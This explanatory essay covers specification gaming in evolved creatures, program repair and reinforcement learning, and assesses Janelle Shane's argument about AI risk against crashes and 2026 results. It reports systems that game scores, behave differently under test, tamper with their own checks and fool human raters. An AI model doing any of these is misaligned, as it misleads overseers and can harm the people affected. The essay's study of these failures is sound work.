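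It is less clear whether this carries over to other images. *SABRE* (2026) introduced an automatically generated test of the same general kind, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3%, compared with 60.3% on VLMBias. The gap may arise because developers have trained their models on examples like those in VLMBias, which has been public since 2025. But the new test was designed to find blind spots, so it may just be harder.

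Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, compared models with people using 554 pairs of images they had made. Each pair had a normal image and one with an altered count, such as a rabbit with four ears. People got 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones right, based on a majority vote of 25 people per image, which cancels out individual slips. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their errors on the altered images were the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of any model on normal images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones.

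The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models still gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time. When the researchers added something, the models did so between 22% and 36% of the time.

Switching on step-by-step reasoning for four of the models raised their average accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 percentage points. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched it off for the main comparison, which might seem unfair. The four were small and medium-sized models with downloadable weights, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems, and more capable models have come out since. Warning all the models that some images were digitally altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, added 4.3 points.

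The problem extends beyond freak animals, but its frequency varies by type of image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduced *PriVE-Bench*, a test in which GPT-5 gave the usual answer instead of the visible one for 84.5% of altered images in the counting category, 66.3% in the medical category and only 14.5% in the industrial category.

### How these failures differ from gaming

Sims's falling towers would score well however often he repeated the test, even on a new stretch of simulated floor, because they would fall just as fast each time. He could discover the problem only by looking at the creatures.

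The share of photographs that a network labels correctly is a fair measure of how well it recognises sheep. A network that relies on grass scores worse on this measure once the test includes photographs of kitchens and empty meadows. Likewise, the number of correct counts is a fair measure of counting, and models that do well on ordinary dogs do badly on dogs with five legs.

The two kinds of failure can look alike during training, because relying on grass satisfies the stated objective 95% of the time. This may be why people have included the ruler story in collections of specification gaming. But the two failures need different remedies. The network that confuses grass with sheep would improve with more varied photographs, or with anything else that made it better at recognising animals. Even if Sims had used more computing power and more varied floors, his objective would still have allowed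 the algorithm to breed towers.

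## How a system satisfies the letter of its goal

Sims's algorithm bred towers because his formula ranked them highest, above every creature that tried to crawl. Sims would have ranked them differently, but the algorithm used only the formula.

A search tries many candidates x and returns x*, the one with the highest measured score M(x) it found. Specification gaming occurs when M(x*) is high but U(x*), its value for the intended goal, is low. Often another candidate would have served the designer better, but the search discarded it because its M was lower.

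### A good measure with a bad maximum

M can match U for almost every candidate but not for the one with the highest M. Suppose a designer measures 1,000 simulated creatures. 999 of them crawl, at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre per second, and their usefulness to her equals their speed. The last one is a tower that scores 2 metres per second by falling over and is no use to her. The correlation between M and U across all 1,000 is 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If she checked M on a random sample, she would probably conclude that it was an excellent measure. But the search picks the tower, because it has the highest M.

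This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking*, a university lecture by Hasegawa-Johnson, gives the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". His example is a government that cannot easily measure what it wants from monetary policy and instead targets a number it can measure. Lehman and colleagues also cite the law, and the similar Campbell's law, to explain their anecdotes about fitness functions. In the example with the creatures, speed is a good measure of crawling until somebody selects for it, because selection then picks the one creature for which the measure is wrong.

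### Measures that leave something out

Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed over a simulated lifetime of ten seconds. The formula did not require the creature to move by its own effort or to be able to keep moving.

Taller towers scored higher because they fell further. If a uniform tower of height h topples without sliding, its centre ends up h/2 away horizontally from where it started. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20, so a 20-metre tower scores 1 metre per second and a 40-metre tower scores 2. Any mutation that lengthens a block therefore raises the score a little. A leg is much harder to evolve because it needs a joint in the right place and a rhythm of forces to drive it, and one without the other may not raise the score at all.

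Some of Sims's creatures also turned somersaults as they fell, which carried them further. He stopped the trick by letting gravity act on each creature before he began to reward movement, so that a tower would fall over too early to score. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, on Sims's website, includes a video of such "Bloopers".

Krcah's jumping creatures exploited two scoring formulas in succession. The first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that got some 7 centimetres off the ground. But a few produced a tall tower that stood still, because the formula counted the centre of gravity's starting height as well as any rise, and Krcah wanted only the rise.

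So Krcah switched to measuring the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. A tower that stands still scores nothing because its base never leaves the ground, but the creature on the long pole won by flipping over. Lehman and colleagues report that such creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. Krcah would have thought the experiment a triumph if he had seen only the numbers, but he looked at the creatures and found out what had happened.

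Krcah could have measured how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting point, which would have ruled out both tricks. But a creature could exploit that formula too, by starting out folded flat and then standing up.

In other cases, the designers left out a requirement so obvious that they never thought to write it down. Christian Gagné's group used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses. The result was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier method had identified as probably the best possible, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used a standard criterion from geology to try to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The algorithm's layouts scored very highly, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept.

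Adding the missing knowledge afterwards does not always help. When Punch's algorithm put all the carbon atoms at one point, the physicists changed their model to keep the atoms apart. The algorithm's next solution had a very low energy but broke a different law of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

### Errors in the simulator

A designer can also choose a sensible formula and then calculate it with faulty software. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets the brake pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without too much stress on the airframe, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations. He got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and became suspicious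 of the simulator.

The simulator's force calculation could overflow. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too big for that space wraps round to zero, like a car's mileage counter. For example, 16 binary digits can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0.

Suppose a simulator stores force this way, in units of 100 newtons, and the aircraft has a mass of 10 tonnes. (These figures are invented.) A braking force of 200,000 newtons slows the aircraft at about twice the acceleration of gravity, which a pilot can easily survive, and the simulator stores it as 2,000. A force of 6,553,600 newtons slows it at about 67 times the acceleration of gravity and would kill everyone on board, but the simulator stores it as 0 instead of 65,536. If the score rewards low stress, the second landing scores higher than the first.

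Between those two forces, braking harder mostly makes the score worse, so a search that made only tiny changes to a gentle controller would be unlikely to reach the loophole. But an evolutionary algorithm usually starts from random candidates, and many of Feldt's first controllers presumably braked extremely hard, which may be why the algorithm found the loophole so early.

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a subtler error. His simulator advanced time in small steps and at first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The error is tiny for slow movements, but when a part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²Δt², where Δt is the step's length and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second.

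When the simulator runs in steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow swing of 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy over a second. A fast twitch of 20 radians per second, about three twitches a second, gains 4% with every step, so after a second it has about fifty times its starting energy. The simulator added energy that real water and muscles would never supply, so creatures that twitched small body parts quickly shot through the water at impossible speeds.

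Other creatures gained energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions. Some of Sims's jumpers triggered an error by knocking two corners of their own bodies together, which threw them into the air. In later work by Nick Cheney's group, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the soft robots to a few cells, making the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them up hard. The robots used these pushes to vibrate along the floor. Cheney's group had to increase the damping, set a minimum body size and change the rule for the time step before the robots moved more realistically.

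The real world has no simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that such a bug is only one form of a false assumption. A designer who asks a system to improve traffic flow may assume, without thinking about it, that the software running the traffic network has no security holes. A capable enough system could discover that it does. Their example is hypothetical, but the argument seems right, since a designer can make a false assumption about a road network as easily as about simulated water.

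### Tests that differ from the real conditions

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and do so faster if they perform certain tasks. He wanted to stop them from getting any faster. After every mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Despite these tests, the organisms' copying speeds began to rise after holding steady for a while.

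The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they seemed harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could keep performing it at that rate afterwards. He finally succeeded by dropping the separate test and tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the normal environment.

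Ofria deleted the organisms that copied themselves fast in the test, so the ones that behaved differently there survived, even though none of them were aware of being tested.

### Checks that a program can empty or alter

GenProg scores a candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Westley Weimer, one of its developers, compared automated repair to a whiny child who objects that he was told to get into the bathtub, but not to wash. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes GenProg's first work on a small web server, which had a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, used by browsers to send data to a site. The five tests for normal behaviour covered things like fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST feature. With one more test, it produced a good repair.

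The test for the sorting program checked only that no number in the output was smaller than the one before it. If the input is 3, 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3 passes, but so do 7, 7, 7 and an empty list. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would rule out the empty list but not the three sevens. For 1, 2, 3 to be the only answer that passes, the test must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. The people who wrote the test had no reason to think about three sevens, because a human programmer would never return them.

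In these cases the program changed only its own output, but the candidate that deleted the files of correct answers changed the test. M was a function of both the program and the files, M(x, files), and running x could alter the files. Since every candidate then got a perfect score, the test must have treated a missing file as if it contained no errors.

Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of interference reward tampering. Designers usually assume that a system cannot affect its own specification, which is true inside a sealed simulator. In the real world, the reward function is stored on a computer and people's preferences are stored in their heads, and a system might be able to change either. Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture, drawing on Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, includes a similar type in which someone manipulates the metric directly without advancing the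 goal.

GenProg also produced programs that got round limits on processor time by sleeping forever, since a sleeping program uses none. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so programs that crashed immediately counted as passing. Weimer suggested that anyone writing tests ask whether a program could pass if it were empty, never stopped or always crashed.

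His slides also include a formula that defines the quality of a repair as the lower of the quality of the repair technique and the quality of the tests. It is a rule of thumb that he did not prove, and a technique can sometimes produce a good repair by luck even with poor tests. But it explains why a single extra test could help the web server so much when the algorithm had not changed.

For the same reason, nobody can judge the repairs by the tests that guided the search. A patch that passes those tests but breaks an untested feature looks the same as a correct one. Smith, Barr and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations of repair tools for relying on the same tests. Even so, Lehman and colleagues say that GenProg often succeeded, and its developers look back on it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) as proof that a program could generate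 useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

### Rewards along the way

If an agent earns points only for finishing a long task, its early, nearly random moves may never earn any, so it learns nothing. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. This makes loopholes more likely, because the agent may earn more by collecting the smaller rewards than by finishing the task.

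The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in a set of racing games for testing learning agents. Most people would say that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of how well an agent raced.

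The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Whether circling beats finishing depends on how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. A reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step counts γ times as much, one on the third γ² times, and so on.

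Suppose that each lap of the lagoon takes ten steps and earns 3 points at the end, and that finishing the race takes 100 steps, earns a prize of 100 points and ends the game. (The real game is less generous to finishers.) The two plans are then worth:

circling forever: 3γ⁹ + 3γ¹⁹ + 3γ²⁹ + … = 3γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

finishing: 100γ⁹⁹

| γ | Value of circling | Value of finishing | Prize needed for finishing to win |
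|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 756 |
| 0.99 | 28.7 | 37.0 | 78 |
| 0.999 | 298.7 | 90.6 | 330 |

The agent circles at γ = 0.95 because the finish is too far off to matter, and at γ = 0.999 because distant rewards count heavily and it can keep collecting them by circling forever. Only the agent with the intermediate γ heads for the finish. A designer who noticed the problem might raise the prize or make the agent more far-sighted by increasing γ, but increasing γ could easily make things worse.

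### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem almost twenty years earlier with a simulated bicycle. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean, and it first had to learn to balance. Randløv explained in her 1998 Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the agent's only feedback was a punishment when it fell over. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned.

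In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a system to ride a bicycle to a goal while balancing. In their first attempts, they rewarded the system for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

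If the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away, it can earn more by circling than by riding straight there. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 60 metres further away, so the agent earns 60 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away earns 1,000 points. Circling earns 1,020 after 17 laps, and the agent can keep earning points for as long as it stays upright.

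*Specification Gaming Examples* describes the bicycle as circling the goal, which cannot be quite right, because a bicycle that stays the same distance from the goal earns no reward for progress. The cover of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is based on the tracks of Randløv's simulated bicycle.

### Making a loop worthless

The obvious fix is to penalize the bicycle for riding away by as much as it was rewarded for riding closer, so that each lap adds no net reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gives the general form of this fix. Klassen's lecture is about this paper and named after it. The paper also describes the football robot that learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

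The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising that situation is. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives a bonus, F, on top of its ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is the change in potential. The bonuses therefore sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state, just as a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended.

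Klassen's lecture has an example with four positions in a row and the goal beyond the last. Every step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. An agent that goes back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip, without limit, and eventually has more than the goal would have given it. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to each step's reward, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back loses 4. Each round trip then loses 2 points, just as it did under the original rewards.

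With discounting, a loop does not come to exactly zero, but it still gives the agent no advantage. Take two positions, A with a potential of 10 and B with a potential of 20, a finish with a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The bonuses are:

- from A to B: 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8
- from B back to A: 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11
- from B to the finish: 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20

An agent that starts at A, goes to B and returns collects 8 + 0.9 × (−11) = −1.9. Each round trip starts two steps after the one before, so it counts 0.81 times as much, and repeating the trip forever adds up to −1.9 / (1 − 0.81) = −10. An agent that goes from A to B and then finishes collects 8 + 0.9 × (−20), which is also −10.

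The totals match because neighbouring terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(B), and the second step, discounted once, subtracts it. Whatever the agent does, only −Φ of its starting position is left. The bonuses therefore change every plan's total by the same amount, so the plan that was best without them is still the best.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in general. They also proved a kind of converse, that a designer who adds bonuses of any other form risks making a worse plan look best unless she knows more about the environment. They showed that good potentials can make learning much faster, too. An ideal potential would equal the total reward the agent can still expect from each position, and in a simple grid world, a fair estimate of this can be calculated from the distance to the goal.

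The theorem protects the designer's original reward, whether or not that reward captures what she wants. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as a shaping reward. In OpenAI's account, however, the whole score came from the targets, and there was no separate reward for finishing the race that they could distort. If a designer turned that whole score into potential-based bonuses, every plan would be worth the same, and the boat would have no reason to prefer any of them. For the theorem to help, she would first have to add a reward for finishing the race.

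Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, including letting the agent imitate human players and having people judge some of its attempts. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. That seems plausible, since the boat was on fire and its failure was easy to see. But a system can also game human judgement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object from the ratings of people who watched it on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

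### Stupid and clever

The boat scored higher than the human players, but it was useless as a racer because it never finished. Feldt's controllers were nearly perfect at keeping the recorded stress low, but any pilot who relied on one would have died. People can correctly call these solutions stupid or clever, depending on whether they judge them by U or by M.

Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about researchers. Finding a loophole is a good sign if a researcher is using Atari games to test how well an algorithm can maximise a given score, but it's a problem if she wants a robot to stack blocks. They compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, a pivotal move that astonished experts in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both solutions were unexpected, but AlphaGo's objective, winning, was also what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues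 say they have no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad ones, and the algorithm has none either, since it works only with M.

The words "clever" and "stupid" don't describe much of what goes on inside the system. A search that tries enough candidates can find a loophole without the insight that "clever" suggests. "Stupid" suggests that a better grasp of the task would have helped, but if one of Sims's creatures had somehow understood walking and had walked at half a metre per second, the algorithm in his experiment would have dropped it in favour of a tower that fell at twice the speed.

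Lehman and colleagues warn against calling the designers stupid, because hindsight bias makes a loophole look obvious once somebody has pointed it out. Krcah had already closed one loophole but did not foresee the next.

Feldt's failed controllers had exposed an error in the simulator that he had not known about, and he went on to develop ideas for using evolution to test software. Lehman and colleagues describe that work as an important early step towards search-based software engineering. A tester would count a controller that breaks the simulator as a success. This changes U but not the controller or its score.

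## The argument that AI is not smart enough

Shane's slogan, that AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough, combines a claim about machines with a claim about the people who use them. She never set it out as a formal argument, but her book, TED talk and interviews together give roughly these steps:

1. AI systems learn patterns from data and lack the background knowledge that people bring to a task.
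2. Without that knowledge, a system cannot recognise a bad instruction or an unwanted result, so it goes ahead.
3. Rebelling against people would take far more intelligence than AI has, or will have for a long time.
4. People overestimate AI and give it important jobs anyway.
5. Therefore people should worry about misplaced trust instead of rebellion.

In her TED talk, Shane illustrated AI's lack of background knowledge with a network that researchers had trained to recognise a fish called the tench. When they checked which part of the picture it relied on, they found human fingers. Anglers prize the tench as a trophy, so many of the training photographs showed somebody holding one, and the network had no way to learn from the data that the fingers were not part of the fish.

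The reading guide to Shane's book describes a more worrying case. During the California wildfires of December 2017, a navigation app sent drivers towards burning neighbourhoods because the roads there had little traffic, whereas a person giving directions would have wondered why they were so empty.

In *The weird world of AI*, an extract from the book, Shane blames salespeople for some of the misplaced trust. She writes that people sell AI as more capable than it is and advertise it as impartial when its behaviour is measurably biased. She told Penumbric that the name "AI" is misleading. Someone who hears that a company uses AI to decide who gets a loan may expect better judgement than a human's, when the program is more like a spreadsheet that weighs a few variables.

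In the extract, Shane also explains why a humorous book can support a serious conclusion. She argues that a program drawing a cat makes the same sorts of mistakes as one sorting medical images, but everyone can see the mistake when the cat has six legs.

The warning about trust does not depend on the claim about rebellion. Even if a machine could rebel, a bank could still be wrong to trust its loan software. Shane needs the claim about rebellion only to justify the word "instead".

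### Two fatal crashes

Shane's gravest examples are two car crashes. In her TED talk, she described one in which a driver was using Tesla's Autopilot on city streets in 2016, although Tesla had designed it for highways. A truck pulled out in front of him and the car did not brake. Shane thought Autopilot had learned to recognise trucks from behind, as drivers usually see them on a highway, and had apparently mistaken the side of this one for a road sign. The book has the same story, according to the review in The Christian Science Monitor.

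The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had been on a highway after all. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the crash happened on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The car was doing 74 miles per hour, and the speed limit was 65. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's path, and the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

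Shane was wrong about the city streets, but her point mostly stands, because the road was a highway with junctions, where a driver could well see a truck from the side. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported the NTSB's finding that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing the car's path. It also quoted the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Tesla's car lacked safeguards to stop drivers from using the system on unsuitable roads. Shane described the AI as confused, while the investigators described a limit in the system's design and a driver who relied on the system beyond that limit.

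The evidence of misplaced trust is strong. EHS Today (2017) reported that the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes but had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, found that his last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash. The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and added that Tesla's design had let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes another crash, on 1 March 2019, in which a Tesla hit a truck crossing a Florida highway.

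In the other crash, on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. When the host of Science Friday raised the case, Shane said that telling a car it will never meet pedestrians outside a crosswalk was "a heck of a thing to tell a self-driving car", and that the software lacked the common sense to question it. Her description was fair, since two days earlier Fortune (2019) had quoted the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

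Shane also said that a car should perhaps brake even if it cannot identify what is in front of it. The NTSB adopted its final report eleven days after the interview, and the findings support this remark even better than the one about common sense.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It was travelling at 45 miles per hour, so she was about 110 metres away, and hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 29 metres. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that the software did recognise a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. By then she was about 24 metres away,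 too close for the car to stop, but full braking from that moment would have reduced its speed at impact to roughly 18 miles per hour, instead of the actual 39.

Uber had designed the system not to make an emergency stop in that situation and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. It relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

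Both crashes support Shane's warning about trust more than her claim that AI is not smart enough. Smarter software might have recognised Herzberg, but Uber could also have made the car safer by leaving a much simpler braking system switched on.

Greater ability can make misplaced trust worse. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A driver will keep watching a car that makes a mistake every few minutes, but if it makes only one a year, she will probably be looking elsewhere when it happens.

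### What a worm's brain measures

Shane told her TED audience that AI had about the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a single honeybee. The comparison is based on neuron counts. According to the reading guide, the networks in her experiments had about as many artificial neurons as a worm has real ones, and the largest networks in the world had slightly more than a honeybee has.

Holloway's *Biological Inspirations for Deep Learning* makes the same comparison, putting both the honeybee and a typical network at about a million neurons, but suggests that networks may improve as they grow, since animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent. The count is equally consistent with Shane's message that AI is feeble and with Holloway's that it has plenty of room to improve.

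A real neuron also does much more than an artificial one. Shane herself criticised comparisons of the two counts in the Penumbric interview, saying that each human neuron was like several artificial ones put together. "Several" may be far too low. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted an account of a study in which researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem needed nearly 1,000 artificial neurons to mimic one neuron from the brain's cortex. At that rate, a network of a million artificial neurons is equivalent to about 1,000 cortical ones, far fewer neurons than a honeybee has.

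But the study measured how hard it is to copy a cell's behaviour, and some of that behaviour may contribute little to intelligence. Similarly, simulating a feather accurately would take a great deal of computing power, even though aeroplanes don't need feathers to fly.

Even a complete inventory of a brain does not reveal how it works. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published the first map of them in 1986. Several groups have since tried to simulate the animal, and ccli writes in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* that all have failed.

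Counting neurons also puts very different abilities on a single scale. By 2019, computer programs could translate between languages and beat the best human players at Go, but they couldn't feed themselves or find a mate, as a worm can. Shane knew this, and told Science Friday that an AI seems smarter the narrower its problem is. The comparison with a worm helps correct readers who imagine the Terminator, but it can't show whether a system could rebel. That depends on abilities such as planning and deception, which nobody can infer from a neuron count.

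### The cake and the corridor

Shane ends a 2018 post on her blog, AI Weirdness, with a different argument for not worrying, based on what is easier for the machine. In her example, the machine bakes a cake because killing all humans would be harder.

There is a real argument behind her joke. A system that searches by trial and error is unlikely to find a plan with thousands of difficult steps when a plan with three steps earns the same score. The argument works only if some harmless plan scores as well as the harmful one and is easier for that particular system to find.

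Shane's own book contains a case where this argument fails. She imagines a simulated robot that has to keep people out of a dangerous corridor during a fire. It learns that killing everyone is the best way to keep them out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people are in the building and the robot loses a point for each one who enters the corridor. If it points people to another exit, five ignore it, and it scores −5. If it stands in the doorway, one person squeezes past, and it scores −1. If it kills everyone, it scores 0. The formula scores a person who died the same as one who left safely, so a search that keeps looking for a higher score will eventually settle on killing everyone, even if pointing was easier to learn. A designer who thought of the problem in advance could add a penalty of 10 points per death, which would lower the score for killing everyone to −1,000 and make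 standing in the doorway the best plan.

The cake example is reassuring because killing *all* humans is hard. Killing the people in one building is much easier, especially for a robot already inside, and many other kinds of harm are easier still. The navigation app sent drivers towards a fire without any elaborate plan, by choosing the quiet roads its makers had told it to look for.

Whether the easy route is harmless depends on who could be harmed by what the score leaves out. The reading guide mentions a Twitter user who trained a program to make as much money as possible from horse races. It learned to place no bets, which hurt nobody. The guide also describes a 2018 paper in which two pricing algorithms, each designed to maximise its own profit, learned to keep prices high together without communicating. In a real market, customers would pay those higher prices. The setting also matters,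 since the controller that braked an aircraft hard enough to kill the pilot did no harm only because the flight was simulated and Feldt checked the result.

Hard tasks also become easier for AI as systems improve. Breaking into a company's computer network used to take skilled people. Until April 2026, no model had beaten even the small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company would presumably be harder to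 attack. Still, the argument that harmful acts are too difficult for AI gets weaker as those acts become cheap.

### Her forecasts and the AI of 2026

In the book, Shane compares worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overcrowding on Mars. Overcrowding would be a real problem if millions of people lived there, so the comparison amounts to a claim that the worry is premature.

She told Science Friday that AI smarter than people would not arrive in our lifetimes and was "probably not even close", and that we would be "stuck with these narrow algorithms for a long time yet". A narrow system does one kind of task, such as filtering spam or playing chess. In 2020 she told Penumbric that she expected human-like AI to take many decades or even hundreds of years. She also said that a master algorithm to coordinate many specialised ones would be hard to build.

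The forecast about narrow systems failed within seven years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves for the method, but the result is clearly not the work of a narrow system like a spam filter. The use of so many agents fits another idea from Shane's book, mentioned in the reading guide, that a powerful future AI might look less like a human than like a colony of ants.

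Ordinary users can get similar help from a general-purpose model. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They used GPT-6.2 Astra, the same model that broke into the simulated company network.

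The three researchers verified the result, simplified it and made it clearer. In 2019, Shane told Gizmodo that AI would become an increasingly sophisticated tool that needed humans as editors. That describes the researchers' role well, but she was thinking of translators who tidy up a machine's first draft, whereas here the ideas came from the machine.

Her forecast about AI smarter than people is harder to judge, because it covers our lifetimes and they are not over. No system is better than people at everything, but "not even close" no longer looks right. Her main reason was that brains are more complex than people think. That may well be true, but it would have delayed AI only if matching human abilities required copying that complexity. The systems of 2026 reached these results without anyone understanding the brain.

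Shane's doubts about reliability have held up much better. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026), a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

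The study used one organisation's tasks and standards, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. Falling short of a professional researcher is also very different from having the brain of a worm. But the study supports Shane's point about trust. An employer who chose between the two leading models by their benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in the quality of their work, and asking the models to judge the work would not have helped.

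### Are the mistakes still the same?

Some years after her book came out, Shane told Scientific American that AI still made the same kinds of mistakes it had made from the very beginning. This was one reason she had been willing to write a book about such a fast-moving subject. She attributed the mistakes to training, which rewards a language model for probable text that sounds correct, whether or not it is true.

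She had given Penumbric a good example in 2020. When she asked a language model how many eyes a horse has, it answered, "Three. Two in front and one in back." The reply is fluent and has the form of an answer, which is what the model had learned to produce.

Some evidence supports her. In 2026, image models still often gave an animal its usual number of legs after researchers had removed one from the picture, much as earlier models had given the plain giraffe spots. But a newer model can make the same kind of mistake much less often, and people deciding whether to rely on a system need to know how often it makes them.

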